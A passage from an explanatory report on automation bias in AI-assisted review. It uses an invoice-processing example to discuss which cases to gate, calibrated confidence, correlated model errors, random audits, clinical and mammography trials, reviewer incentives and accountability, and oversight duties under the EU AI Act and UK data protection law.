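The best evidence that a gate can keep working in a busy workplace is Adelman's trial of typed patient details, but each clinician had only about 224 ordering sessions in the whole trial. An invoice clerk with 500 cases a day would handle that many in less than half a day.

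People may also bypass the gate. Doctors deferred Samal's alert without having to give a reason, and developers turned off their agents' prompts. Designers often provide the bypass for a good purpose, such as putting off a decision until the next visit. An accounts team that lets clerks refer illegible delivery notes to a colleague should expect clerks to label more notes illegible on busy days. Comparing daily referrals with daily invoices would show whether this is happening.

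Managers can also relax the gate, and they have good reason to when suppliers are waiting to be paid. They might cut a 30-second wait to five seconds, let clerks approve invoices in batches, or have the software fill in the number of units. Each change clears the queue while the gate still appears to be in place. Removing a gate may even be more honest than keeping an ineffective one, because everyone can then see that nobody is checking.

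In one stage of *If I Had All the Time in the World*, eye doctors looked at designs that would make them form their own view or justify their decision. They generally thought these steps could help them stay focused during the day, but many worried about the extra time and saw more value in using them for complex cases. Only six doctors took part in this stage, and nobody measured whether the designs made them more accurate.

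A company can prevent some of this by setting a maximum volume in the gate's specification. Each clerk has time for 120 proper checks a day, so the company should also specify what happens to a clerk's 121st invoice and who may shorten or suspend the gate when the queue grows. A separate route for emergencies keeps one urgent payment from becoming a reason to relax the gate for everyone.

Seeded errors can show when a gate begins to fail. The company should compare each clerk's detection rates early and late in a shift, on quiet and busy days, and in the first and third months. Comparing different clerks could confuse the effect of a long shift with differences between people who work quickly and slowly. If detection falls during the day but recovers the next morning, shorter sessions or a change of task might help. If it falls month after month, the clerks may have learned to pass the gate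 without thinking, and a different design is worth trying.

None of this gives the 20 clerks more time. They can properly check 2,400 of the day's 10,000 invoices, so the company has to choose which ones.

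## Deciding which cases to gate

A gate helps on invoices where the AI is wrong, does some harm where it is right, and takes time on all of them. Since the clerks can't check everything properly, the company should gate the invoices where the expected benefit most exceeds the harm and the time.

### The gating rule

| Symbol | Meaning | Illustrative value |
|---|---|---|
| p | Probability that the AI's recommendation on this case is wrong | Varies by case |
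| g | Rise in the chance of a right decision when the AI is wrong | 0.19 |
| h | Fall in the chance of a right decision when the AI is right | 0.05 |
| C | Cost of accepting a wrong recommendation | £50 |
| D | Cost of losing a right recommendation | £5 |
| T | Cost of the time the gate takes | 10p for 20 seconds |

With probability p the AI is wrong, and the gate then saves C with probability g, so its expected benefit is p × g × C. With probability 1 − p the AI is right, and the expected loss is (1 − p) × h × D. The time costs T either way. The gate is therefore worth using if

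p × g × C > (1 − p) × h × D + T

Solving for p gives the break-even error rate:

p > (h × D + T) ÷ (g × C + h × D)

The meal experiment showed a 19-point gain (g) and an estimated five-point loss (h). If we ignore time and treat both kinds of mistake as equally harmful, the gate does more good than harm when the AI is wrong on more than 0.05 ÷ 0.24 of cases, or about 21%. If accepting a wrong recommendation is ten times as harmful as rejecting a right one, the break-even rate drops to 0.05 ÷ 1.95, or about 2.6%. Few companies would keep an invoice system that was wrong one time in five, so a gate like this on every case makes sense only where accepting a wrong recommendation is by far the more harmful mistake.

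If a clerk's time costs £18 an hour, a 20-second gate adds 10p per invoice and raises the break-even rate from 2.6% to 3.6%. A three-minute gate with the same effect on accuracy adds 90p and raises it to almost 12%. By the same rule, if the AI is wrong on 2% of invoices, the 20-second gate saves money on any invoice where a missed error would cost more than about £91.

The least certain number here is h. Rounding alone could put it anywhere from 0.03 to 0.07, and the break-even rate for equally costly mistakes from 14% to 27%. A company needs to measure its own values by trying the gate on seeded errors and on matching cases where the AI is right. It should estimate g separately for each type of error, since g is close to zero for errors that clerks can't recognise. An invoice that may contain an obscure tax mistake should go to a tax specialist, however likely the AI is to be wrong.

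A clerk's wage is the right price for her time only if the company can hire more clerks. If the hours are fixed, time spent on one invoice is unavailable for others, so the company should rank invoices by net benefit per minute and gate them in that order until the hours run out. Suppose one invoice has a 10% chance of being wrong, an error on it would cost £50, and its gate takes 20 seconds. The net benefit is about £2.18 a minute. Another invoice has only a 2% chance of being wrong and its gate takes three minutes, but an error would cost £2,000. If both gates change accuracy by the same amounts, the second has a net benefit of about £2.45 a minute, so that invoice should come first.

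### Estimating the cost and the risk

The cost of an error, C, is usually easier to judge in advance than the probability of one. It depends on the amount at stake and on whether anyone can undo the mistake. If the company overpays a regular supplier by £500, it can deduct the money from the next invoice, but £500 sent to a fraudster's account is probably gone. A simple policy is to gate every payment above a set amount and every payment to new bank details.

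Selecting cases by cost misses small errors, which can add up to more than the large ones. A supplier who learns that the gate starts at £5,000 can avoid it by sending two bills for £2,600 each. If the same AI supplies both the recommendation and the rating, both can be wrong for the same reason. A system that doesn't notice changed bank details will recommend payment and also rate the payment as routine.

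To estimate p, the company can start with the AI's stated confidence. A confidence score is *calibrated* if it matches how often the AI is right, so that recommendations made with 90% confidence are right 90% of the time. The company can calibrate a raw score by grouping past cases with similar scores and calculating the share of recommendations in each group that were right. *Unequal Uncertainty* (2025) describes a soft gate based on such scores, which it calls *selective friction*. The reviewer always sees the AI's prediction, and a yellow flag appears when the prediction is uncertain. The paper notes that people struggle to interpret information about uncertainty, which is a reason to tie the score to a required step instead of just displaying it.

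Suppose the system is 99% confident about 9,000 of the day's 10,000 invoices and 89% confident about the other 1,000, and that both figures are accurate. It then makes 90 errors in the first group and 110 in the second. Gating all 10,000 invoices would catch 38 more errors but lose 490 correct recommendations, for a net loss of £550 before the cost of time. Gating only the 1,000 uncertain ones would catch about 21 more errors and lose about 45 correct recommendations, for a net gain of about £820, or £720 after the cost of time.

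The 90 confident errors never reach the gate. If the confidence scores are accurate, leaving these errors alone is the right choice, because at an error rate of 1% the gate costs more than it saves. But if the system is really wrong on 5% of the invoices it is 99% sure about, 450 errors go through, and the rule would have gated the whole group at the true error rate. The scores alone would not reveal this. *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* also suggests using the AI's probabilities to decide which recommendations need more scrutiny, but warns that a model can be confidently wrong and that reviewers may need other evidence to notice.

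### When a second system agrees

A company could instead run a second AI on each invoice and gate those on which the two disagree. This works well if the systems make different mistakes, but language models often make the same ones. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared models' answers to thousands of multiple-choice questions. On one set of questions, when two models were both wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time on average, compared with 33% for random guessing. More accurate models shared more errors, even after the researchers allowed for shared developers and similar sizes. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025) also found that models' mistakes become more alike as the models become more capable.

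The problem may be worse for invoices, because if the only choices are to pay or not to pay, two systems that are both wrong must give the same answer.

Adding more models helps only if the company uses them well. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) found that models that got a legal question wrong chose the same wrong option 87% of the time. A majority vote of 15 models was right on 84.3% of the questions, while the best single model was right on 90.5%. At least one model was right on 98.4%, so another model had the right answer to at least five in six of the questions that the best model got wrong. A gate triggered by any disagreement would catch most of the best model's errors. But it would also appear whenever a weak model got an easy question wrong, and with 15 models that could happen on a large part of the queue.

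A checker that works differently from the AI is less likely to make the same mistakes. For example, a plain program that compares the invoice with the purchase order can't misread a sentence the way a language model can, although both will fail if the purchase order is wrong.

*Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) also prefers targeted friction to uniform friction, and suggests basing the trigger on the reviewer's behavior. The software could ask for an independent judgment when her approvals keep getting faster. This might interrupt a run of approvals made without reading, but it would also interrupt a clerk who speeds up because she has reached 30 identical phone bills.

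### Why some cases must be random

A random sample is meant to show whether the company is right to leave the other invoices ungated. Unlike selection by cost, confidence or disagreement, it doesn't depend on somebody's idea of where errors are likely. It is a poor way to catch errors, because if 1% of the confident recommendations are wrong, a random 100 of them will contain about one error.

For example, a sample of 300 invoices from the confident group should contain about three errors if the AI is wrong on 1% of them, and about 15 if it is wrong on 5%. Chance will rarely make one rate look like the other. Seeded errors can't be used to estimate the AI's error rate, because they measure how well the clerks check. Clerks also miss many errors even behind a gate, so the sampled invoices need a blind re-review.

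The random sampling has to continue for as long as the system is in use, because a software update or a new supplier's invoice layout can make the AI wrong on cases it used to get right without lowering its confidence. Random checks also give clerks a reason not to assume that an ungated invoice is safe. If clerks start approving ungated invoices without checking them, the gate has reduced error detection on those invoices, and the company should include that loss when it evaluates the gate.

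In a day, the 20 clerks might apply the 20-second gate to the 1,000 uncertain invoices and give a full three-minute check to another 300 invoices on which an error would cost thousands of pounds, plus 100 chosen at random. The full checks would take 20 hours and the gate about five and a half. Out of 120 hours, that leaves about 35 seconds for the ordinary review of each of the remaining 9,600 invoices, including the 1,000 with the gate.

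The company may not need to gate a whole case. *When Should Humans Step In?* (2026) looks at which parts of a decision to send to people. Its rule favours the parts that matter most to the outcome and where a person's judgment is hardest to predict from the AI's assessment. The researchers tested it on reviews of papers submitted to a machine learning conference, splitting each review into ten aspects. Predictions that used human judgments on three well-chosen aspects matched those that used all ten. The human judgments came from existing reviews, so no reviewer worked this way in the test. The equivalent for an invoice would be asking the clerk only for the delivered quantity and the bank details.

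### Hiding advice that is probably wrong

A selective design can also withhold the AI's recommendation on risky cases and leave the reviewer to decide alone. In *Selective Prediction Reduces the Negative Effects of Automation Bias Overall*, Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues (2025) tested this on 259 clinicians who treat hospital patients with acute respiratory failure. Each patient could have any combination of pneumonia, heart failure and chronic lung disease, or none of them, and each condition had its own treatment. The clinicians worked on three cases alone and then on six with an AI that rated the likelihood of each condition. For about half of the clinicians, chosen at random, the software hid the wrong ratings and displayed a message that the model was deferring to the clinician.

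For conditions the AI got wrong, clinicians chose the right treatment 62% of the time when working alone and 50% when they saw the wrong rating. Hiding the rating recovered only part of the loss. Clinicians who saw the message also failed to give a needed treatment more often than when they worked without AI, especially if they had never used AI in their practice. They may have taken the missing rating as a hint that the patient didn't have the condition, even though they had confirmed beforehand that it wasn't one.

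The researchers used the true diagnoses to choose which ratings to hide, and only about 11% of the hidden ratings were right. A real hospital's software would have to estimate which ratings were wrong, and would show some of the wrong ones. Even with this advantage, the design changed the kind of mistake people made, and in these patients a missed treatment may do more harm than an unnecessary one. An accounts team that hides recommendations on doubtful invoices should therefore measure wrong payments and wrong refusals separately.

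### Support that software learns to adapt

A designer can let software learn which kind of help works best in each situation instead of writing rules by hand. In *Offline Reinforcement Learning for Adaptive Support in AI-Assisted Decision-Making*, Buçinca, Swaroop and colleagues (2026) did this with *reinforcement learning*, in which software learns which actions earn the highest reward. "Offline" means that the software learns from stored records rather than by experimenting on people while they work.

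The task was to choose the better of two sets of exercises for a fictional person, such as someone with osteoporosis who wants to build muscle. The method had four steps.

1. The researchers collected data from 142 online participants, who each answered 24 questions with one of four kinds of support. They got no help, an explanation without a recommendation, both together, or both on request. The software assigned the support largely at random. The simulated AI was right 75% of the time.
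2. They sorted every question into one of 64 situations, or *states*. A state recorded which of four concepts the question tested (such as safety), whether the AI was right, whether the person was high or low in need for cognition, and how well she had done at the start and on earlier questions about the same concept.
3. For each state s and kind of support a, the software estimated a value Q(s, a). It started with a guess and corrected it after every answer:

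   Q(s, a) ← Q(s, a) + α × [r + γ × max Q(s′, a′) − Q(s, a)]

The reward r is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, and α sets the size of each correction. The term max Q(s′, a′) is the value of the best support in the next state s′, and γ sets how much future rewards count. In each state, the finished policy gave the support with the highest Q.

The researchers set γ to zero to maximise immediate accuracy, so the formula does little more than keep a running average of how often people were right with each kind of support in each state. The 142 participants gave 3,408 answers across 256 combinations of state and support, or about 13 per combination, so many of these averages must have been rough.

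In an experiment with 316 new participants, people with the accuracy policy still did better than people who always saw a recommendation and an explanation. Those high in need for cognition got 75% right, compared with 71% for the AI and 59% for people alone. In a second experiment with 964 participants, the policy also beat explanations alone and support chosen at random. This time it was people low in need for cognition who outperformed the AI, by 77% to 73%.

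The main limitation is that the software had data on whether each AI recommendation was right. When the AI was wrong, the policy mostly gave no help, or offered help only on request to people low in need for cognition, who rarely asked for it (21% of the time, against 52% for the others). Because each question had only two options, the software could have scored 100% by picking the other option whenever the AI was wrong. The researchers acknowledge that this part of the set-up is unrealistic and used it to keep other factors out of the results. The experiments show how much a company could gain by adapting support if it had a near-perfect detector of AI errors. If the policy relied on a confidence score instead, it would presumably show people the errors the AI made with high confidence.

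The researchers also trained a policy to help people learn the task. It beat the accuracy policy only for people low in need for cognition, and only in the first experiment. In the second experiment, people in this group who always got an explanation without a recommendation learned more than those who also saw recommendations. But they made more mistakes when the AI was wrong, which suggests that getting people to think about an explanation doesn't necessarily protect them from a misleading one.

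A learned policy is also harder to inspect than a fixed rule. *Adaptive Human-AI Collaboration* (2026), a review of such systems, found nine that learned when to intervene and six that used fixed rules or thresholds. It describes rules as easy to inspect but brittle when conditions change. Learned policies adapt to the person, but hardly any of the work reviewed addressed what such a policy should be allowed to do. An accounts team can more easily explain to an auditor why every payment over £5,000 has a gate than why the software left one clerk's invoices ungated on a particular day.

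### Measuring where people do better than the AI

Designers have too many possible arrangements to test. In *Designing Human-AI Collaboration* (2025, revised August 2026), Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky show how to choose one using two measurements: how often the AI gives each level of confidence, and how often people decide correctly when they see each level.

Their participants judged whether statements drawn from Wikipedia were true, with help from OpenAI's GPT-4o, a 2024 model that had no web access in this test. If the AI gives a calibrated probability x that a statement is true, following the AI is right with probability x or 1 − x, whichever is larger. V(x) is people's accuracy on statements to which the AI gives probability x. A person should decide if V(x) is higher than the AI's accuracy, and the AI should decide alone if it is lower.

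In the first stage, 1,501 people judged 30 statements each. When the AI gave even odds, they were right 62% of the time, against 50% for the AI. They beat the AI only when the probability it gave was between 33% and 69%, and outside that range they would have done better to follow it. The researchers then used these measurements to predict the accuracy of five designs and tested those designs on new participants.

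| Who decides | What people see from the AI | Predicted accuracy | Actual accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| People decide everything | Nothing | 67.3% | 68.9% |
| People decide everything | One of three levels of probability | 73.2% | 72.5% |
| People decide everything | The exact probability | 73.5% | 72.3% |
| AI decides when confident, people decide the rest | Nothing | 74.8% | 74.7% |
| AI decides when confident, people decide the rest | The exact probability | 75.1% | 74.9% |

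All five predictions were within two percentage points. Dividing the cases between people and the AI raised the score above the 73.3% the AI would have achieved alone. Showing people the AI's probability on the cases left to them added almost nothing.

The method assumes that people's accuracy depends only on the probability they see, not on how the designer selected the cases. This was nearly true here, though people without AI did slightly better than predicted, probably because statements that are easy for the AI are also somewhat easier for people.

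Unlike people with automation bias, these participants gave too little weight to the AI, mainly because they were too sure of their own information. The design that worked for them could therefore be wrong for clerks who approve everything. It also treats both kinds of mistake as equally serious, though the researchers explain how to use other goals. The procedure is the most useful part for a company, which could measure its clerks' accuracy at each level of AI confidence, with and without the gate, to get a separate g and h for each level. The experiment didn't include gates, so the company would have to check its predictions in a trial, as the researchers did.

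Letting the AI decide the cases it is confident about also means that nobody sees its confident errors. People may overlook many of them anyway, since participants in the first stage spent about 40% less time on a statement when the AI was certain it was true than when the AI gave even odds.

Agarwal and colleagues also estimated what would happen with GPT-5.6 Sol, a leading OpenAI model in mid-2026, with web access. The best design would leave 13.9% of statements to people, down from 45.5% with GPT-4o. It would be right on 86.7% of statements, compared with 86.4% for Sol alone. If people decided everything with Sol's help, accuracy would fall to 83.0%. These estimates assume that people respond to the new model's probabilities as they did to the old one's. The researchers also examined 20 of Sol's apparent errors and found that 12 came from a wrong or ambiguous answer in the database, while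 the other eight were genuine. A better model therefore still makes mistakes, but people who check it add less on average.

### A breast screening programme that chose its cases

The Swedish mammography trial used this kind of selection at high volume. It randomly assigned about 106,000 women to standard screening, in which two radiologists read every scan without AI, or to AI-supported screening, in which an AI system gave each scan a risk score from 1 to 10. One radiologist read each scan scored 1 to 9, and two read each scan scored 10. The radiologists saw the score, and for scores of 8 and above they could also see marks on suspicious areas after a first look without the marks.

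Lång, Josefsson and colleagues, in *Artificial intelligence-supported screen reading versus standard double reading*, an interim report on the first 80,000 women, show where the radiologists found cancers in the AI group:

| AI score | Women | Radiologists per scan | Cancers found | Women screened per cancer found |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1–7 | 30,464 | One | 6 | About 5,000 |
| 8–9 | 6,351 | One | 30 | 212 |
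| 10 | 2,875 | Two | 208 | 14 |

The second radiologist read about 7% of the scans, but these contained 85% of the cancers found. In the full trial, radiologists did 61,248 readings with AI, 44.2% fewer than the 109,692 without it (Hernström, Josefsson and colleagues, 2025, *Screening performance and characteristics of breast cancer*).

Gommers, Hernström and colleagues (2026) report in *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* that screening also found a larger share of cancers with AI (80.5%) than without it (73.8%). In both groups, 98.5% of women without cancer got a correct all-clear. Cancers found between screenings were less frequent with AI, at 1.55 per 1,000 women compared with 1.76 without it. That difference could be due to chance, but the result rules out a large increase.

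The trial tested the whole workflow rather than a remedy for automation bias. The AI group had the scores, the marks and the new division of work together, and the other group had none of them. Nobody planted wrong scores or measured how often radiologists followed them. The marks could have raised detection by pointing out cancers that radiologists would have overlooked, even if the radiologists also trusted some wrong scores.

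Lång and colleagues intended the AI's scores to influence radiologists. They expected a low score to make radiologists less likely to call back a healthy woman, and a high score to make them less likely to dismiss a cancer. The rate of false alarms was the same in both groups, which they take as a sign that the AI did not bias radiologists harmfully. The equal rates are weak evidence about omission errors, because a radiologist who trusts a wrongly low score misses a cancer without raising a false alarm. Lång and colleagues also warn that overreliance could grow over time.

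This system makes a confident error when it gives a cancer a low score. The interim report cites earlier studies of the same AI version in which only 45% of the cancers that appeared between screenings had received a score of 10. Many of the others were probably not visible on the scan, so a second radiologist would not have found them all. But in the trial, the six cancers with scores of 1 to 7 were found only because a radiologist still read every scan.

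Some researchers are considering whether to remove that last reading. In *A novel statistical framework for quantifying risks and benefits of AI automation*, Bernstein, Chung and colleagues (2026) used 114,229 past mammograms to work out how a clinic could set a score below which no radiologist looks at the scan. The clinic would still need to send a random share of the low-scoring scans to radiologists, or it would learn about the AI's misses only when women came back with symptoms.

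## Incentives, accountability and legal duties

An invoice clerk can know how the system fails, read the delivery note that the gate shows her, notice that the supplier's bank details look odd, and still press "Approve". Training and gates affect what she notices, but whether she acts on it depends partly on how her employer treats people who reject recommendations.

### What rejecting costs the reviewer

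In the earlier model, a clerk rejects a recommendation only if she thinks the chance that it is wrong is above W ÷ (V + W), where V is the value to her of catching an error and W is the trouble that a wrong rejection causes her. Her manager can change both without touching the software:

| Situation | V | W | She rejects only if she is more than |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 10 | 5 | 33% sure of an error |
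| Her manager blames her for late payments | 10 | 20 | 67% sure |
| Her manager overrules four in five of her rejections, right or wrong | 2 | 5 | 71% sure |
| Both | 2 | 20 | 91% sure |

These numbers are invented. In the last row, a clerk who is 90% sure that an invoice is wrong will still approve it, so more training in spotting errors won't help much in that case.

Feedback can also push a payments clerk towards approval. If she wrongly rejects a payment, the supplier will phone the next day, while a payment she approves to a fraudster may come to light months later, and nobody may trace it to her. She therefore hears about most of her wrong rejections and few of her wrong approvals.

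A quota also discourages reviewers from checking AI recommendations, even if nobody blames anyone. If a reviewer must clear 500 invoices in an eight-hour day, she has just under a minute for each, so every three-minute check puts her more than two minutes behind.

The ICO describes a hiring manager whose software marks candidates red, amber or green. The manager was trained to review every score, but concentrates on the green candidates and only glances at the red ones before rejecting them. Employers couldn't consistently show the ICO how they stopped managers from relying too heavily on the scores when there were many applications.

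### Making people answer for their decisions

Accountability gives reviewers a reason to check, but its effect depends on what they are accountable for. In *Accountability and automation bias*, Skitka, Mosier and Burdick (2000) told students that they would be accountable for different aspects of their performance on a simulated flight task. Those accountable for overall performance or decision accuracy made fewer omission and commission errors. Accountability for response speed or the tracking task did not reduce these errors. An employer who judges clerks by the number of invoices they clear holds them accountable for speed.

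*Automation Bias*, by Mosier, Skitka and colleagues, found that imposing accountability on professional pilots had no significant effect. But pilots who said they felt accountable for their performance checked the automation more and made fewer errors. The researchers found this pattern only after the experiment, and careful pilots may be more likely to feel accountable. Imposing accountability may have added little because pilots already answer for their decisions at work.

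*Does Accountability and an Automation Decision Aid's Reliability Affect Human Performance* reports on 52 students who identified targets in a simulated combat task with an automated aid. Students whose aid was right 60% of the time made more errors than those whose aid was right 80% of the time, but this difference disappeared among students who were accountable. The result is encouraging, though the groups were small. Wilkins notes that most accountability research concerns people dealing with other people, and surprisingly little concerns work with automation.

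Accountability can also worsen decisions if the reviewer answers to someone with a known preference. *Differences in Algorithm Reliance for Operating and Reporting Decisions*, by Aghazadeh, Lambert and Ulla, cites research in which accountable people often worked harder and decided better, but sometimes decided worse because they anticipated what a third party wanted. For example, a clerk who reports to the manager in charge of paying suppliers on time knows that he prefers her to approve payments. She would do better to report to someone who cares only whether the decision was right, such as an internal auditor.

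Telling people that they are responsible may not be enough. In the hiring task by Kupfer and colleagues, a briefing on legal responsibility did not clearly improve people's choices. The responsibility may have felt hypothetical to students playing HR professionals.

### Bonuses and feedback

In *Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial*, Shaw and Nave (2026) tested financial incentives and feedback together. Participants answered questions adapted from the Cognitive Reflection Test, which uses puzzles with a tempting wrong answer. In the best-known one, a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together, and the bat costs $1 more than the ball. Many people say the ball costs 10 cents, but it costs five. Participants could consult an AI chatbot, which the researchers had secretly instructed to answer some questions correctly and others incorrectly.

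The third study had 450 online participants. About half earned 20 cents and an entry in a $20 lottery for each right answer, and learned after every question whether they had got it right. The others received no bonus or feedback.

| | No bonus or feedback | Bonus and feedback |
|---|---|---|
| Rejected the AI's answer when it was wrong | 20.0% | 42.3% |
| Followed the AI's answer when it was right | 87.6% | 92.2% |
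| Right answers on a question without AI | 42.4% | 64.2% |
| Right answers when the AI was wrong | 30.7% | 45.5% |
| Right answers when the AI was right | 68.5% | 81.0% |

The first two rows cover only questions on which people consulted the chatbot. On those questions, overreliance fell from 80% to about 58%, and underreliance fell too. This result is unusually good because warnings and forcing functions have often reduced one while increasing the other.

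Participants with the bonus and feedback still followed most of the AI's wrong answers. Among those who used the chatbot at least twice, accuracy was 84.8% when the AI was right and 40.6% when it was wrong, a gap of 44 points. Without the bonus and feedback, the gap was 50 points.

Part of that gap is harmless, because a good AI helps people with questions they can't answer alone. But a faulty AI also made people less accurate than they were on the question they answered without AI, by about 12 points among people without the bonus and feedback and about 19 points among people with them. Each person answered only one question without AI, and chance could explain the difference between the two losses. Still, there is no sign that the bonus and feedback made a faulty AI less harmful. They improved people's reasoning in general, and the faulty AI undid part of that improvement.

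Participants were also more confident on the questions with AI than on the one without it, and about equally confident whether the AI was right or wrong. A ticked box beside the statement "I am confident that this payment is correct" would therefore be poor evidence that a clerk had checked the payment.

The second study, with 485 people, is relevant to quotas because it tested a time limit. A limit of 30 seconds per question lowered accuracy without AI from 46.9% to 32.6%. Among frequent users of the chatbot, it lowered accuracy on questions where the AI was wrong from 20.4% to 12.1%. The limit didn't make people who had asked for advice noticeably more likely to follow it when it was wrong, perhaps because they already followed about three-quarters of wrong advice without a limit. Unanswered questions counted as wrong, so some of the drop in accuracy came from people running out of time.

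These gains seem to conflict with the greenhouse gas task by Beck and colleagues, in which a bonus made no meaningful difference. Feedback may have produced most of the gains in Shaw and Nave's study, because it showed people that the chatbot had misled them, which a bonus alone can't do. Everyone who got the bonus also got the feedback, so the study can't separate the two effects. The tasks also differ. Most adults can solve the bat-and-ball puzzle if they think for another minute, but extra effort won't help someone who doesn't know a reporting rule. Money did help in the maze experiments by Vasconcelos and colleagues, where extra effort was also enough to find the answer.

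An accounts team should therefore try feedback first, which takes little extra work if the team already plants errors. Any bonus it adds should reward both catching wrong recommendations and accepting right ones, because paying only for rejections would lead reviewers to reject more of both. Individual scores on a few planted errors are too noisy to base pay on, so a team bonus is safer.

### What the EU AI Act requires

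The EU's AI Act names automation bias in its rules for high-risk systems. High-risk systems include those used for purposes the Act lists, such as credit scoring, and AI in some products already subject to EU safety rules, such as medical devices. An ordinary invoice system is unlikely to count as high-risk.

*Article 14*, as published on the European Commission's page, requires providers, the companies that supply a system, to design it so that people can oversee it effectively. They must supply it in a form that enables overseers "to remain aware" of the tendency to rely on it too much, and to override its output or decide not to use the system.

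Article 14's awareness rule is close to a training duty, and a provider might try to meet it with a paragraph in the manual. That would amount to a warning, and warnings have worked poorly in experiments. The article also mentions suitable interface tools and built-in safeguards, so it allows forcing functions but doesn't require any particular one.

The Act sets a stricter rule for remote biometric identification, such as identifying a person by their face in camera footage. The organisation using the system may not act on a match until at least two people with the necessary competence, training and authority have separately verified and confirmed it. The two-person rule does not apply to police, migration, border control or asylum work where EU or national law considers it disproportionate, which could exempt many of the most likely users.

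The word "separately" matters because a second check catches fewer errors when it depends on the first. When two people each accept 40% of false matches, 16% get past both if their mistakes are independent, but 40% do if the second person always follows the first. The nurses who double-checked medicines show how easily the second check loses its independence.

None of Article 14 applies yet in December 2026. High-risk duties were due to start on 2 August 2026, but the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed them, partly because the technical standards were late. The full text in the Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) gives the new dates:

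| Systems | Article 14 applies from |
|---|---|
| High-risk uses listed in the Act | 2 December 2027 |
| High-risk AI in products under existing safety law | 2 August 2028 |

A system already in use on the relevant date is exempt until its design changes significantly. But if it is meant for public authorities, its provider and users must comply by 2 August 2030 even without such a change.

A weaker duty now requires organisations that supply or use AI to take measures to support their staff's *AI literacy*, but they don't have to guarantee that anyone reaches a particular level. The amending law softened this duty because the stricter version didn't suit every organisation and burdened smaller ones. An employer could probably satisfy it with a general AI course, a kind of training with some of the weakest evidence behind it.

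### When human involvement is meaningful

Under data protection law, the rules for a decision about a person depend on whether it is really automated. They cover decisions with legal or similarly significant effects, such as refusing someone a job or a loan. In the UK, new rules took effect on 5 February 2026. As Erskine-Fox explains in *Automated decision-making in a post-DUAA world*, they allow fully automated decisions of this kind, with safeguards, where the previous rules generally banned them.

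A decision is fully automated if no person was meaningfully involved in it. The ICO's *What does the UK GDPR say about ADM?* (2026), which is draft guidance, says that the person involved should:

- review the decision at a point when the review can still affect the outcome
- be able to influence that outcome
- have the discretion and authority to change the decision
- have the training to understand the system's logic, outputs, limits and risks
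- take into account the data and factors behind the decision

The reviewer should check every decision, and the organisation should keep a record of each check. Occasional spot checks aren't enough, because the decisions nobody checked had no human involvement. By this standard, if a hiring manager rejects candidates the AI marked red without checking them, those rejections are automated, even though a person clicked the button.

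This limits the use of selective gates. An employer can put a gate on only the doubtful candidates, but if managers then accept the recommendations for the others without real review, those decisions count as automated. The employer must either review them properly or apply the safeguards, which include letting candidates contest the decision and ask for a human review that is more than a token one. The ICO's *What are the ADM safeguards?* makes clear that this later review doesn't replace human involvement before the decision.

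Regulators have long stressed that reviewers need authority. The ICO quotes guidance from the European Data Protection Board, which represents the EU's regulators, that a reviewer needs "appropriate authority and capability to change the decision". In 2019, according to Data Protection Report, the ICO added that reviewers must be confident that nobody will penalise them for overriding the AI. A clerk whose manager blames her for every late payment lacks that confidence, even if her job description gives her the authority to override.

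The UK guidance was still a draft in August 2026. It will inform a statutory code of practice, and Arnold & Porter expects that courts will have to take the code into account (*The ICO's New Statutory Duty to Produce an AI Code of Practice*, 2026). The ICO's *ADM impact assessment* (2026) refers to evidence that organisations apply the idea of meaningful involvement inconsistently.

The EU's Court of Justice applied a similar test in a case about the German credit agency SCHUFA. If a lender's final decision depended decisively on the agency's automated score, the decision could count as automated even though someone at the lender had the power to decide otherwise. Laux and Ruschemeier (2025), in *Automation Bias in the AI Act*, conclude that an organisation could follow the AI Act's oversight rules and still be making automated decisions under data protection law. Proposed amendments to that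 law were still being negotiated when the AI Act's new dates took effect, according to White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act*.

### Can anyone test for awareness?

Laux and Ruschemeier doubt that authorities can easily enforce the awareness duty. Awareness is a state of mind, and it is rarely possible to tell from one bad decision that automation bias caused it, since the overseer may have made the same mistake without the AI. Rerunning the work as an experiment after something has gone wrong would be slow and expensive. *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (2025) likewise says that traditional compliance tests can't easily assess such requirements.

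Sometimes nobody can say what the right decision was. Laux and Ruschemeier discuss a hiring system whose provider treats a result as fair if the selection rate for a minority group is at least 80% of the highest group's rate. The system selects three of ten women and four of ten men, so the women's rate is only 75% of the men's. An overseer might reject the result as unfair or accept it after considering the circumstances. If both choices are defensible, accepting the result isn't evidence of automation bias.

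They also object to the way the Act divides responsibility. The provider has to enable awareness of automation bias, but the employer controls the workload, training and working conditions that also cause it. The reviewer could easily be blamed for a mistake. If a clerk approves a wrong payment, for example, the provider can point to the warning in its manual and the employer to a certificate showing that the clerk was told about the bias in training.

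On one reading of the EU AI Act, a provider must do more than issue a notice about automation bias. Article 14 requires oversight to be effective, so the provider must also find out whether the notice worked. Article 26 requires the organisation using the system to give overseers the necessary competence, training, authority and support. This plausibly extends the duty to make overseers aware of automation bias to employers, as far as employers control its causes. Under this reading, an employer who sets an impossible quota can't shift the responsibility to a reviewer by sending them on a course.

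They propose that experts look for proof in the records, for example by checking whether the timing of decisions suggests lapses of attention. They think testing each oversight arrangement experimentally might be the gold standard, but doubt that lawmakers will require anything so costly.

For work like invoice review, that seems too pessimistic. A company that already plants errors can show an authority what share of them its reviewers catch, without proving what anyone was thinking. This works less well for judgments like the one in the hiring example, where no one can plant an error that everybody would recognise as one. Any test should also measure underreliance, meaning how often reviewers reject correct recommendations. Laux and Ruschemeier warn that the Act may encourage providers to make overseers too suspicious, which could harm the employer and the people whose cases the overseers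 wrongly decide.

### What to show an auditor

An auditor needs evidence of what reviewers do and what happens to them when they reject an AI recommendation, because certificates and policies show only what the organisation intended.

| Question | Weak evidence | Better evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Do reviewers catch errors? | Training certificates | Detection rate and underreliance on seeded cases, by type of error |
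| Do they have time? | A policy that every case needs a check | Cases per reviewer per day, beside the time a proper check takes |
| Can they reject? | A "Reject" button | The share of rejections that managers reversed, and a blind re-review of those cases |
| Does rejecting harm them? | A statement that nobody will blame them | Targets, bonus rules and the appraisals of those who reject most |
| Do they learn from mistakes? | An annual refresher course | The dates on which they heard about errors they had approved |
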